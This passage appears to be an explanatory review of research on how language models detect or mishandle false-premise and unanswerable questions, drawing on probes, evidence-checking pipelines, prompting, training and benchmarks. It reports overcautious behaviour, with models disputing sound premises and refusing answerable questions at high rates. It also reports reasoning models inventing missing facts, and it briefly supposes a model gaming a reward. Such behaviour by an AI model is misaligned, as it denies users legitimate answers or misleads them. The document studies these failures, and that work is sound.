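Sparse features can also miss plausible names. Ferrando and colleagues tested their features on the titles of 283 real songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity feature was active on 53% of the titles in Gemma 2 2B, 55% in Gemma 2 9B and 76% in Llama 3.1 8B. A detector using only this feature would have missed 24% to 47% of the songs, depending on the model. Song titles often consist of ordinary words, and some of the titles tested may have matched older songs. The same would be true of many invented book and film titles.

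A question can also attach an invented thing to a real name. One altered query in UnknownBench asked how many goals Ronaldo had scored "in his Skewintenk", and Llama 2 70B replied that Cristiano Ronaldo had scored seven. The made-up word is strange enough that a detector could have flagged it, but the model may have answered because the footballer's name was familiar. The unknown-entity feature can respond to an invented title even when a famous band appears just before it, as it did with "Turquoise Submarine". Ferrando and colleagues did not test which signal has more effect when a question contains both a known and an unknown name. The default-refusal account suggests that the known name could suppress a refusal that the invented one would otherwise produce.

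Recognising names does not help when every name in a false-premise question is familiar, as in the question about Marie Curie and uranium. A system has to check the claim itself to catch that error.

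## Checking a question's assumptions against evidence

A system can catch the error in "When did Marie Curie discover uranium?" by looking up who discovered uranium. Probes and confidence scores depend on what a model learned in training, but a lookup can draw on an encyclopedia or the web. The lookup also shows which assumption is false, so the system can correct it.

In 2021, Kim and colleagues described a procedure in which a system lists a question's presuppositions, checks each one against a document, and tells the user if one fails. Two of the researchers first examined 100 unanswerable questions from Natural Questions, a collection of Google queries paired with Wikipedia pages. They agreed that 30 rested on an assumption that the linked page did not support.

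Researchers also tested whether people want to hear about failed assumptions by having five raters compare replies to 100 unanswerable questions. The raters preferred replies that explained which assumption had failed, such as "we could not verify that you can buy" a Japanese dwarf flying squirrel, to replies that said only that the question was unanswerable. The researchers had polished these explanations by hand, so the result shows the value of a system that produces them perfectly.

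In 2023, Kim and colleagues released (QA)², short for "Question Answering with Questionable Assumptions", to test how systems handle such questions. It consists of real search queries, half of them with a false premise, according to *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026). One false-premise query is "Where was the Titanic built Southampton", though the ship was built in Belfast.

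### One question, step by step

The system first lists the question's assumptions. For the uranium question, these might be that Marie Curie existed, that uranium exists, and that Curie discovered it.

It then searches for evidence on each one. A search for the third assumption might return two passages. A passage from a biography describes Curie's work on the rays that uranium gives off and her discovery of radium in 1898. A passage from an article on uranium credits Martin Klaproth with identifying the element in 1789.

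Next, a checker compares each passage with the assumption. Kim and colleagues used models trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. The biography neither implies nor contradicts the assumption, because it does not mention who discovered uranium. The passage about Klaproth contradicts it, because he identified uranium before Curie was born.

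The reply depends on what the checker found.

| Result of the check | Reply |
|---|---|
| Evidence supports every assumption | The answer to the question |
| Evidence contradicts an assumption | Curie did not discover uranium. Klaproth identified it in 1789. |
| No contradiction, but an assumption lacks support | I could not verify that Curie discovered uranium. |

If the search had returned only the biography, the third reply would have been the right one.

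### Assumptions that the list leaves out

Kim and colleagues used handwritten rules to list each question's assumptions. The rules matched triggers, which are words or constructions that signal a presupposition, such as "when", "the" or a possessive "'s". They produced 162 presuppositions from 53 questions, and 83% of these were valid. Most of the invalid ones were ungrammatical, and a few were things the question did not assume. For example, "bachelor's degree" produced the assumption that a bachelor has a degree.

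That 83% doesn't measure how many assumptions the rules missed. The rules covered six kinds of trigger and left out rarer ones such as "too" and "again". They would also miss an assumption that no particular word signals. For example, in one question from the Cancer-Myth dataset, which Wang and colleagues used, someone mentions a nephew with retinoblastoma, an eye cancer, and asks about guide-dog breeders for children who lose their sight to it. The asker seems to assume that the boy will go blind, but never says so.

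Newer systems have a language model list the question's assumptions. In one version, the model first turns the question into a statement, such as "Marie Curie discovered uranium in a certain year", which makes the main assumption explicit. Missing an assumption at this stage is a serious error because the later steps never check it.

### Passages on the right subject that settle nothing

Search systems usually rank passages by their similarity to the query, often using embeddings. As in a distance-based detector, similarity is a poor guide, because a passage can closely match a question without helping to check its assumption. If a question assumes that Marie Curie discovered uranium, a passage about her work with uranium will rank highly whether or not it mentions who discovered the element.

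Direct evidence against a false premise may not exist. Kim and colleagues point out that texts rarely state what is not the case. Encyclopedia writers have little reason to mention that Mars has no stock symbol, and no page will mention that the invented town of Oudervelde does not exist. A search for Oudervelde would probably return pages about Oudenaarde.

Peng, Evfimievski and colleagues (2025), in *ELOQ*, measured how often a search returns a relevant document that lacks the answer. They collected 2,000 news articles from 2024 and had a language model list the main claims in each. They then hid a third of the claims at a time and had the model predict them from the rest. After several rounds, many claims still fit the article's subject but no longer matched its content. The model discarded any that the article supported and turned the others into questions. Annotators checked 216 of the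 dataset's answerable and unanswerable questions and agreed with 95% of the labels.

The researchers ran the unanswerable questions as queries in five search systems. Depending on the system, the article behind the question ranked first for 46% to 56% of the queries and in the top ten for 75% to 85%, even though it did not contain the answer.

They also gave models the article and the question together. With a basic prompt, GPT-3.5 recognised in only 14% of cases that the article didn't answer the question, and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 71%. Llama reached 92% with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, but that prompt also told it to say when a question had no answer, so the gain may not come from the reasoning. Every question in this test was unanswerable, so the scores don't show how many answerable questions the models would have rejected.

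### Treating missing evidence as contradiction

One ELOQ question asks how Justin Jefferson's catching ability influenced the Minnesota Vikings' decision to pick him in the first round of the 2020 NFL draft despite his lack of speed. The accompanying article is about injuries and doesn't mention the draft. But the Vikings did pick Jefferson in that round, so a system that treats unsupported claims as false would wrongly reject a true one.

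Kim and colleagues worded their replies as "we could not verify" instead of "it is false". The distinction matters for their data because, according to Yu and colleagues, most of the assumptions in Natural Questions that a given page fails to support are not false when judged against wider knowledge.

Checking whether evidence supported a question's assumptions was difficult even with a correct list of them. After correcting the list by hand, Kim and colleagues labelled 462 assumptions by whether the linked Wikipedia page supported them. Their best checker was right 79% of the time on the test portion, compared with 78% for always choosing the more common label. Its advantage was larger in average F1, which gives both labels equal weight (0.60 compared with 0.44).

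The way they combined evidence may have contributed to the errors. Their inference models could not read a whole article at once, so they tested its sentences $s_1, \dots, s_n$ separately and counted the presupposition $P$ as supported if

$$\#\{i : s_i \text{ implies } P\} \ge k$$

with $k = 1$. This rule would work with a perfect model, but a small error rate adds up over a long article. If the model wrongly found support in 1% of sentences, and these errors were independent, the chance of at least one in a 200-sentence article would be $1 - 0.99^{200}$, or about 87%. Testing sentences separately also misses contradictions that depend on two facts together, such as the date of Curie's birth and the date when Klaproth identified uranium.

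Finally, the researchers added the presuppositions and the checker's verdicts to the input of a question-answering model. Its accuracy at telling answerable from unanswerable questions rose only from 69.5% to 70.3%. When asked who played David Brent's girlfriend in *The Office*, the model had originally named an actress who played no such character, but with the added information it abstained. It switched from answering to abstaining on 11.9% of the unanswerable questions but appears to have started answering another 9.2%. Among answerable questions, it stopped abstaining on 6.7% but seems to have started abstaining on 9.1%. The model therefore probably improved slightly on unanswerable questions while getting worse on answerable ones.

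### The cost to ordinary questions

The August 2026 study by Wang and colleagues examined this drawback directly. In its main pipeline, a language model lists a question's presuppositions, a checker labels each one "true" or "false", and the model writes a reply. If any label is "false", the instructions call for a correction. The checking prompt allows only those two labels, so the checker cannot mark a presupposition as uncertain when it lacks evidence.

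The researchers tested Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model from Google, and four smaller open models: Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Gemma 4 E4B. They used four datasets:

- (QA)², the search queries described above.
- CREPE, the questions from Reddit's ELI5 forum.
- Syn-QA², which swaps names in Wikidata facts to produce questions such as the year in which Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe.
- Cancer-Myth, whose questions a language model wrote from common myths about cancer and physicians verified.

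The models received either no passages, the four most similar passages, or all the passages collected for a question. Gemini could also search the web.

Another copy of Gemini scored the replies from 1 to 5. For a false-premise question, a 5 meant the reply clearly corrected the premise and explained the error. For a sound question, a 5 meant the reply did not challenge the question, while a 1 or 2 meant it disputed the premise. The table compares Gemini's direct answers with the pipeline's, both with web search.

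| Dataset | False premises fully corrected, direct | False premises fully corrected, pipeline | Sound questions disputed, direct | Sound questions disputed, pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer-Myth | 29% | 67% | 0% | 37% |
| (QA)² | 82% | 88% | 0% | 8% |
| Syn-QA² | 89% | 93% | 9% | 23% |
| CREPE | 70% | 71% | 0% | 4% |

The pipeline made a large difference to false premises only on Cancer-Myth, where it also disputed more than a third of the sound questions. Smaller models could do much worse. On Syn-QA² with four passages, the pipeline raised Llama's share of full corrections from 73% to 81%, but it also raised the share of sound questions that Llama disputed from 35% to 87%.

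#### Where the errors come from

To find the cause, Wang and colleagues skipped the listing step and gave the checkers each question's actual presuppositions, which were already known to be true or false. The table shows how often three of the models correctly labelled the false presuppositions and the true ones.

| Checker | Evidence | Syn-QA², false | Syn-QA², true | Cancer-Myth, false | Cancer-Myth, true |
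|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 92% | 74% | 93% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Four passages | 95% | 68% | 95% | 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Web search | 94% | 76% | 96% | 31% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 96% | 23% | 97% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | Four passages | 95% | 44% | 94% | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | All passages | 99% | 13% | 100% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 92% | 26% | 96% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Four passages | 97% | 32% | 97% | 13% |

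The smaller models' near-perfect scores on false presuppositions are little evidence that they could tell true from false, because they also labelled most true presuppositions false. A model trained further on medical text accepted at most 33% of the true presuppositions in Cancer-Myth. More evidence did not reliably help. Llama did better on true presuppositions with four passages than with none, but it did worst when given every passage. With four passages, extra reasoning lowered Gemini's accuracy on the true presuppositions in Syn-QA² from 68% to 53%.

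Checking several assumptions per question makes over-rejection worse. Kim's rules produced about three assumptions per question. If a checker accepted each true assumption 76% of the time and its errors were independent, only 44% of sound questions with three assumptions would pass. Gemini's pipeline did better on Syn-QA², presumably because many assumptions are easy to confirm, for example that Anne Frank existed.

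#### How much the cost matters

Whether the pipeline is worth using depends on how many questions have false premises. Wang and colleagues labelled 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found that about 13% did. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 7% to 21%. They then combined the average score on false-premise questions, $V_F$, with the average on sound ones, $V_T$:

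$$V = 0.13\,V_F + 0.87\,V_T$$

On Cancer-Myth with web search, Gemini's direct answers average 2.21 on false-premise questions and 5.00 on sound ones, for a combined score of 4.64. The pipeline averages 3.70 and 3.71, for a combined score of 3.71. Wang and colleagues conclude that answering directly is the best method overall. With these averages, the pipeline would have the higher combined score only if more than about 46% of the questions had false premises.

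The combined score favours direct answers, though its name, "overall QA performance", doesn't indicate this. A reply to a sound question gets 5 for treating the question as normal, even if the answer is wrong, so a system that never challenged a premise would always get full marks on sound questions. A lost point also counts the same on sound and false-premise questions, but a cancer patient might reasonably accept some needless corrections to avoid having a dangerous belief confirmed. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that false premises may be more common in medicine and law than in WildChat.

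The study is still strong evidence against judging these systems by false-premise questions alone. It is weaker evidence against checking assumptions in general, because it included no checker that could return "not enough evidence".

### When the evidence is damaged

Even a relevant passage can be ambiguous or contradict itself. In *RefusalBench* (2025, published at EACL 2026), Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues tested how over 30 models and model variants respond to such defects. They started with 100 questions from Natural Questions that all their leading models answered correctly from the passage. They then used language models to alter the questions or passages in 176 ways across six categories: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, false premises, the wrong level of detail, and requests for opinions or predictions that facts cannot settle.

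Each category has three levels of severity. At the lowest level, a competent model should still be able to answer, so the benchmark also measures how often models reject answerable questions. The main set has 1,600 items with one passage each, and a harder set has 1,506 items with several documents each. A human expert approved 93% of a sample from the main set and 88% of a sample from the harder one.

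A refusal counted as correct only if the model also identified the right category of defect. Claude 4 Sonnet did best with single passages, at 73%, but fell to 36% with several documents, where DeepSeek-R1 did best at 47%. GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the single-passage items that called for a refusal, but it also refused more than 60% of the answerable ones. Models that missed fewer defects tended to refuse more answerable items (correlation −0.78), much the same trade-off as in the study by Wang and colleagues.

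Models often chose "missing information" when the question had a different defect, most often ambiguity or the wrong level of detail. A model that made this mistake on a false-premise question would tell the user "the document doesn't say" instead of correcting the premise.

The abstract of *RefusalBench* claims that neither scale nor extended reasoning improves performance, but the paper's results only partly support this. In the OLMo 2 family, refusal accuracy rose from 5% to 19% between the smallest and largest models, and Llama 3.1 70B scored about three times as high as the 8B version. Only the Qwen 1.5 family stayed low at every size. The result on reasoning comes from Claude 4 Sonnet alone, whose refusal accuracy rose by less than one percentage point when it was allowed to reason for up to 4,096 tokens. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores may not apply to newer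 ones.

### Compared with signals from the question alone

Checking the uranium question against evidence can show that Klaproth identified the element and give the user a source to read, while a probe can flag the question but not supply the correction. Checking evidence can also use facts newer than the model's training data, and it works with closed models. *Don't Let It Hallucinate* (2025) describes a version that translates the question into a logical form and checks it before the model answers, so it doesn't need the model's token probabilities. The paper reports that the logical forms helped most with questions that take several steps of reasoning.

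Checking assumptions adds work to every question. With three assumptions, a system might need three searches and five model calls: one to list the assumptions, three to check them and one to write the reply. A probe needs only the hidden states that the model computes while processing the question.

For small models, a probe may also detect more false premises than the model's own answers do. Wagner's best probe for Qwen2.5 7B had an AUROC of 0.77 on CREPE. If its scores follow bell curves, it would catch about a third of the false premises while rejecting 7% of sound questions. In Wang's study, a Qwen model of the same size, using the pipeline without passages, also disputed 7% of CREPE's sound questions but clearly corrected only 23% of the false premises. Without the pipeline, it corrected 24% and disputed 2%. On the ELOQ questions that annotators had checked, Peng and colleagues similarly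 found that classifiers trained on hidden states did better than asking the same models directly. One based on a 3-billion-parameter Llama roughly matched a 70-billion-parameter Llama that had to answer the question itself.

A developer could combine the two methods by running the evidence check only on questions that a probe flags. Suppose the probe flags 56% of false-premise questions and 20% of sound ones, as Wagner's probes roughly would on CREPE, and the checker wrongly disputes 25% of the sound questions it receives. If the probe's errors are unrelated to the checker's, the combined system would dispute only 5% of sound questions and would search for evidence far less often. But it would miss at least 44% of the false premises, because the probe would never pass them to the checker.

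## Prompting and training models to abstain or correct the premise

Instead of running a separate evidence check, a developer can tell the model to point out false assumptions. This adds only a sentence to the prompt, but the instruction applies to every question, including the sound ones. A developer can also train the model to abstain or object. Either method is useful only if the model objects to bad questions much more often than to good ones.

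### Telling a model to challenge false assumptions

Wagner tested such an instruction in a pre-registered pilot. He used 240 questions from CREPE, the dataset from Reddit's ELI5 forum. Half had a false premise, and he had not used any of them to train his probe. Llama 3.1 8B answered each question with two prompts. In one, Wagner asked only for a short answer. In the other, he also told the model that if the question contained a false assumption, it should briefly say what was wrong instead of answering.

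With the plain prompt, the model disputed none of the false premises. With the added instruction, it disputed 74% of them, but also 57% of the sound questions. In one case it objected that "Neosporin is not an antibiotic", although the ointment contains three antibiotics.

The 0% figure probably understates how often small models object without being told to. Wagner counted only replies that denied the premise in one of several fixed phrasings, and limited replies to the plain prompt to 24 tokens. Qwen2.5 7B also scored 0% with this prompt, but in Wang and colleagues' study it corrected about a quarter of CREPE's false premises when it answered directly.

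With the instruction, Llama caught 74% of false premises but also rejected 57% of sound questions. The instruction seems to have made Llama more willing to object without making it better at telling false premises from true ones. Llama's AUROC on Wagner's premise check was only 0.65. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC that rejects 57% of sound questions would catch about 76% of false premises, close to Llama's 74%.

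Wagner then used the probe to choose the prompt for each question. The 35% of questions with the worst answerability scores got the challenge prompt, and the rest got the plain one. For comparison, he also gave the challenge prompt to a random 35%. The table shows the share of questions that each model disputed.

| Questions that got the challenge prompt | Llama 3.1 8B, false premise | Llama 3.1 8B, sound | Qwen2.5 7B, false premise | Qwen2.5 7B, sound |
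|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| A random 35% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| The 35% that the probe rated worst | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

Without the probe, Qwen disputed sound questions slightly more often than false premises, so its objections gave a user no information about the premise. With the probe, both models disputed false premises more often than sound questions. On the same bell-curve assumption, Llama's rates of 42% and 14% correspond to an AUROC of about 0.73, roughly what the probe achieved alone. The probe therefore accounts for nearly all of the system's ability to distinguish the two kinds of question, and the prompt gets the model to write an objection.

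#### How many of the objections would be right

Half of the questions in the pilot had a false premise, which is far more than most systems would receive. The next table applies Llama's rates to 1,000 questions with different shares of false premises. These shares include a quarter, which is about the share in CREPE, and 13%, which Wang and colleagues found in a small sample of real chatbot conversations. The calculation assumes the probe's threshold stays the same.

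| Share of false premises | Challenge prompt for all: right / wrong objections | Probe decides: right / wrong objections |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 185 / 428 | 105 / 105 |
| 13% | 96 / 496 | 55 / 122 |
| 5% | 37 / 542 | 21 / 133 |

If 25% of questions had false premises, half of the probe-guided system's objections would be right. At 5%, only about one in seven would be right, and the system would still accept 29 of the 50 false premises in 1,000 questions. These estimates are imprecise because the pilot had only 120 sound questions. The system wrongly objected to 14% of them, with a 95% confidence interval of about 9% to 22%, so the 133 wrong objections expected at 5% could be anywhere from about 85 to 205.

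Wagner's table does not support his claim that the probe "roughly triples challenge precision". In the balanced sample, precision rises from 56% (74 of 131 objections) to 75% (42 of 56), an increase of about a third. He may have meant the ratio of right to wrong objections, which is 3 to 1 with the probe, but that ratio was already 1.3 to 1 without it.

An objection to a false premise can also contain a false correction. Wagner used a natural language inference model to compare the replies to the challenge prompt with CREPE's reference corrections. By this measure, Llama gave a correct objection to 47% of the false-premise questions and Qwen to 61%. Among Llama's explicit objections, 53% contained a correction that matched the reference. If that rate also held for the questions that the probe selects, about 56 of the 105 right objections in the first row would contain a matching correction.

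The automatic comparison can reject a correct explanation that is worded differently, so the true share may be higher. But some of the rejected corrections were made up and stated confidently. A user who asked about the discovery of uranium might learn that Curie did not discover it, but then read the wrong name instead of Klaproth's.

### Contradictions within a question

A prompt may work better when the error is visible in the question itself, because the model then needs no outside facts to notice it. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with PCBench, a benchmark of flawed mathematics problems. In one problem, a library has 50 books, of which half are in English, 10% in German and the rest in Spanish, but another sentence gives the German share as 20%.

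PCBench has 1,200 base problems, with 100 for each combination of four kinds of error and three levels of difficulty. Two kinds are contradictions, one between stated facts and the other between the facts and something that follows from them. In the other two, the problem comes with a partly or fully worked solution that contains a mistake, and the model has to continue the solution or answer a related question. Each problem has an original version, a flawed version, and a flawed version with an instruction to check for errors.

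A reply counted as a success if any part of it identified and explained the specific flaw. The table gives success rates on flawed problems for eight of the 15 models.

| Model | No instruction | Told to check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28.2% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 67.7% |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% |
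| Qwen3-235B, without reasoning | 24.7% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, with reasoning | 35.3% | 70.1% |

The instruction to look for errors helped every model, and o4-mini went from almost the lowest possible score to one of the highest. A reply had to name the actual flaw, so indiscriminate objections cannot explain the gain. o4-mini could evidently find most of the errors but rarely mentioned them without the instruction.

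Li and colleagues did not test the instruction on sound problems, so their results do not show how often it leads a model to invent an error. Wagner's pilot shows why this matters, because Qwen's 76% would have looked like a success if he had tested only false premises. All 15 models also date from 2025 or earlier.

Kirichenko and colleagues tried a more general instruction on AbstentionBench, their benchmark of 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention. They wrote a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's question, describing the kinds of question a model should not answer directly. The prompt made both ordinary and reasoning models abstain more often on such questions, without a significant loss of precision.

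Precision falls when bad questions are rarer, as the CREPE calculation showed, so this result does not guarantee a low rate of over-rejection in ordinary use.

### What ordinary training teaches

Researchers can also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Hu and colleagues did this in 2023 with FalseQA, their dataset of absurd questions paired with sound ones. They found that a few hundred examples (256 in one case) were enough to teach language models of the time to distinguish the two kinds, and that the models could also write reasonable explanations of the errors. When they mixed some general questions into the training, the models could handle both false-premise questions and ordinary ones.

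Hu and colleagues concluded that the models already had the necessary knowledge and that training taught them to use it. This is plausible for a question about a fish walking down a street. But training on 256 examples may not help with the uranium question, because a model that never learned who identified uranium can't use that fact. The result is also mainly of historical interest, since recent models handle FalseQA's questions easily without this training.

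Most models now go through several rounds of training after they have learned to predict text, and few of these rounds aim at abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues measured their effects with Tülu 3, a series of models whose developers released a copy after each stage. They started from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and compared three stages:

1. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example replies.
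2. In preference training, it learns from pairs of replies, one of which people or another model preferred.
3. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and earns a reward when a program confirms that the result is correct.

The first two stages increased abstention on most kinds of question that called for it, except those with missing context, such as a word problem without one of its numbers. Abstention on these questions fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training data contained few examples of this kind. The third stage reduced abstention overall, and tests on a 70-billion-parameter version gave consistent results.

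The third stage might do this because of how it scores answers. If a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, whereas "I don't know" earns nothing. Training with this reward therefore makes guessing more likely. The effect could then spread to questions that have no correct answer, even if the training data included none.

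### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps before their final answer, and their training usually relies heavily on rewards for correct results. AbstentionBench suggests that this training often makes models less likely to notice a problem with the question, even though the extra steps could give them more chances to do so.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were made from, pairing DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less often, on average, on questions that called for abstention. They also abstained less often on such questions in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training focuses on.

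For some of these tests, the researchers deleted everything before the final question in problems from well-known benchmarks, removing essential facts. Reasoning models often made up the missing facts and calculated an answer. They sometimes expressed doubt in their reasoning but not in the final reply. s1.1 answered more of the complete problems correctly than Qwen 2.5 did, so the training had worked as intended on answerable questions.

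More reasoning didn't reliably improve abstention. When s1.1 was forced to answer after a limit of 512 to 4,096 reasoning tokens, raising the limit increased its accuracy on answerable problems, but its abstention on unanswerable ones stayed about the same on one dataset and fell on another. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

The average drop of 24% comes from only two pairs of models, and the responses were marked by a small language model that agreed with human labels 88% of the time. But Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, found a similar pattern in six pairs. Overall, even though the prompt warned that information might be missing, the reasoning versions were worse at abstaining than at answering, while the reverse was true of the ordinary versions.

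The evidence is less consistent for false or contradictory premises. In AbstentionBench, o1 did better than GPT-4o on two of the false-premise datasets, though not on the benchmark as a whole. In PCBench, all three sizes of Qwen3 found more flaws unprompted when reasoning was on, by 6 to 11 percentage points, but DeepSeek-R1 found only half as many as DeepSeek-V3. Reasoning may well affect missing information and contradictions differently, because a model can invent a missing number but can discover a contradiction when it tries to use both facts.

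#### Noticing the problem and answering anyway

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, studied how reasoning models fail. They gave five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters 1,000 mathematics problems that other researchers had made unsolvable, for instance by deleting a condition. They prompted the models to reply "I don't know" and give a reason if a problem lacked information or had no solution.

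Some failures were complete answers that relied on invented details, such as a $9.99 handling charge that the problem never mentioned. In other failures, the model kept reasoning until it ran out of its 10,000 tokens, often returning to the same difficulty. One such problem used the symbol ⊗ without defining it, and the model kept proposing meanings for it.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the models had detected the flaw by interrupting their reasoning at various points and asking for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases where the model had run out of tokens, it gave a correct "I don't know" at least once. The same happened in a smaller but notable share of the cases with invented details.

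The researchers also asked the models, at the same points, to explain why the problem was unanswerable, and high percentages of the explanations were correct. However, this request presupposes a flaw, so it could prompt a model to find one it had not noticed. Probes trained on hidden states from the reasoning provide evidence without this hint. In most models, they distinguished solvable from unsolvable problems with over 80% accuracy by the end of the reasoning.

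Liu and colleagues used these probes to improve abstention without retraining the models. Their system monitors a model's hidden states as it reasons and encourages it to abstain when the signal of an unanswerable problem is strong enough. The table shows results on the same dataset of altered problems and their solvable originals.

| Model | Abstained on unsolvable problems, before | After | Solvable problems answered correctly, before | After |
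|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 17% | 61% | 62% | 61% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21% | 74% | 70% | 67% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37% | 74% | 70% | 68% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54% | 78% | 67% | 65% |

The gains were large, while accuracy on solvable problems fell by less than 3 points in four of the models and rose slightly in Qwen3-8B. The models also gave the right reason for most of their abstentions. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, for example, abstained on 61% of the unsolvable problems and correctly explained the flaw in 53%.

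This looks much better than the probe-guided prompt on CREPE, but Liu and colleagues had an easier task. They trained their probes on 2,000 pairs of problems from the same dataset, with the same kinds of alteration. The flaws are also visible in the text, unlike many of CREPE's false premises.

Simply ending the reasoning earlier also helped. Dynasor-CoT, other researchers' method for stopping once further steps seem unnecessary, raised R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's abstention from 21% to 56%. But accuracy on solvable problems fell more, from 70% to 63%.

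### Rewarding a model for stopping

If reasoning models often notice that information is missing but keep reasoning anyway, training could reward them for stopping at that point. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested this idea in September 2026. They first found that the models could identify the missing information in an unanswerable task within about the first quarter of their reasoning. In a separate experiment, 83 people took about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones and usually recognised which was which.

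The training used a method called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes several replies to the same question, and each gets a reward $r_i$. If $\mu$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, the advantage of a reply is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes replies with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The researchers' reward for a reply is

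$$r_i = 0.5 + 0.5\,\text{acc}_i - 0.5\,\frac{n-k}{n}$$

Here $\text{acc}_i$ is 1 if the model answers an answerable question correctly or abstains on an unanswerable one, and 0 otherwise. The reasoning has $n$ sentences, and sentence $k$ is the first to mention that information is missing. Another language model finds that sentence.

Suppose a model identifies in sentence 5 that a number is missing, continues to sentence 20 and then correctly abstains. Three-quarters of its reasoning came after it identified the problem, so it earns 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.375 = 0.625. If it had stopped at sentence 8, it would have earned about 0.81. If it had invented the number after 20 sentences instead of abstaining, it would have earned 0.125.

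A model could also raise its reward by not mentioning the gap until the last sentence. Tsvilodub and colleagues checked for this and found that total length fell instead, while the first mention stayed at about the same sentence or came earlier.

They trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. About 60% of the training questions were unanswerable. They compared their reward with two others, one for accuracy alone and one that also penalized length. The table gives averages over the four models.

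| Reward | Change in accuracy on answerable questions | Reasoning tokens, unanswerable | Reasoning tokens, answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 1,261 | 1,055 |
| Accuracy only | −0.02 | 1,170 | 1,068 |
| Accuracy and length penalty | −0.09 | 243 | 275 |
| Accuracy and stopping at the gap | −0.03 | 591 | 689 |

With the reward for stopping at the gap, the models' abstention rate on unanswerable questions rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points (the figure in the paper's abstract is 14.7%), and their reasoning became 44% shorter. But abstention improved with all three rewards, including the one for accuracy alone. Much of the benefit may therefore come from training on unanswerable questions and giving credit for abstaining on them, which the usual reward for correct results doesn't do. The clearest advantage of the reward for stopping at the gap is that it shortens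 reasoning with little loss of accuracy. The plain length penalty shortened reasoning further but reduced accuracy more.

It is less clear how much this training would help with false premises. Half of the test questions were school mathematics problems, either complete or made unanswerable by one missing value. The other half came from AbstentionBench, where false premises are one of six categories. The training also rewards a sentence about missing information, but the problem with the uranium question is a false claim. The training and test questions also came from the same two benchmarks, so part of the gain could reflect familiarity with how unanswerable questions are written in those benchmarks.

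### Models released in 2026

Nearly all the models discussed so far are small, old or both. Peter Gostev's BullshitBench covers more recent commercial models. Arena, a site that ranks AI models, describes the benchmark's second version as 100 nonsense questions about software, finance, law, medicine and physics that use real technical terms in a plausible structure. One example, quoted in Ashita Orbis's blog post *Benchmarking "Bullshit Detection"*, asks about "pyloric resonance frequency calibration" in databases, although "pyloric" refers to the outlet of the stomach.

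Three language models grade each reply as clear pushback, partial recognition or acceptance of the nonsense. Their grades agree about 80% of the time. Arena lists results for 88 configurations, counting the same model at different reasoning levels separately. These are some of the best rates of clear pushback for each developer's models.

| Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
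| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent version | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |

The gap between the top and bottom of this table is too large to attribute to the graders, although one of them was Claude Sonnet 4.6, the leading model. Smaller differences are less reliable. Arena reports that Claude models hold the top 11 places, with the eleventh scoring 74%, but it also reports a score of 78% for Qwen 3.5, so at least one of these claims is wrong.

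Larger models tended to do better, but DeepSeek V3.2, with 685 billion parameters, did much worse than Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion. Scores for Anthropic's models also rose quickly, from 43% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Arena concludes that specific training choices probably matter more than size, which is plausible, but which choices made the difference cannot be determined from the scores. Extended reasoning did not reliably help, and in several model families it reduced the rate of clear pushback.

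BullshitBench contains only nonsense questions, so a model that called every question nonsense would score 100%. As with FalseQA, odd combinations of words may also reveal that its questions are nonsense, so a high score is weak evidence that a model would catch the error about Curie and uranium.

The study by Wang and colleagues is more informative about commercial models because it included sound questions. When answering CREPE questions directly, Gemini 3 Flash fully corrected 70% of false premises and disputed almost no sound questions. It was far more selective than the small models in Wagner's pilot, but it could search the web, and the prompt and scoring also differed. No comparable results have turned up for Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, both released in September 2026, and Arena's undated ranking covers only earlier models, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.
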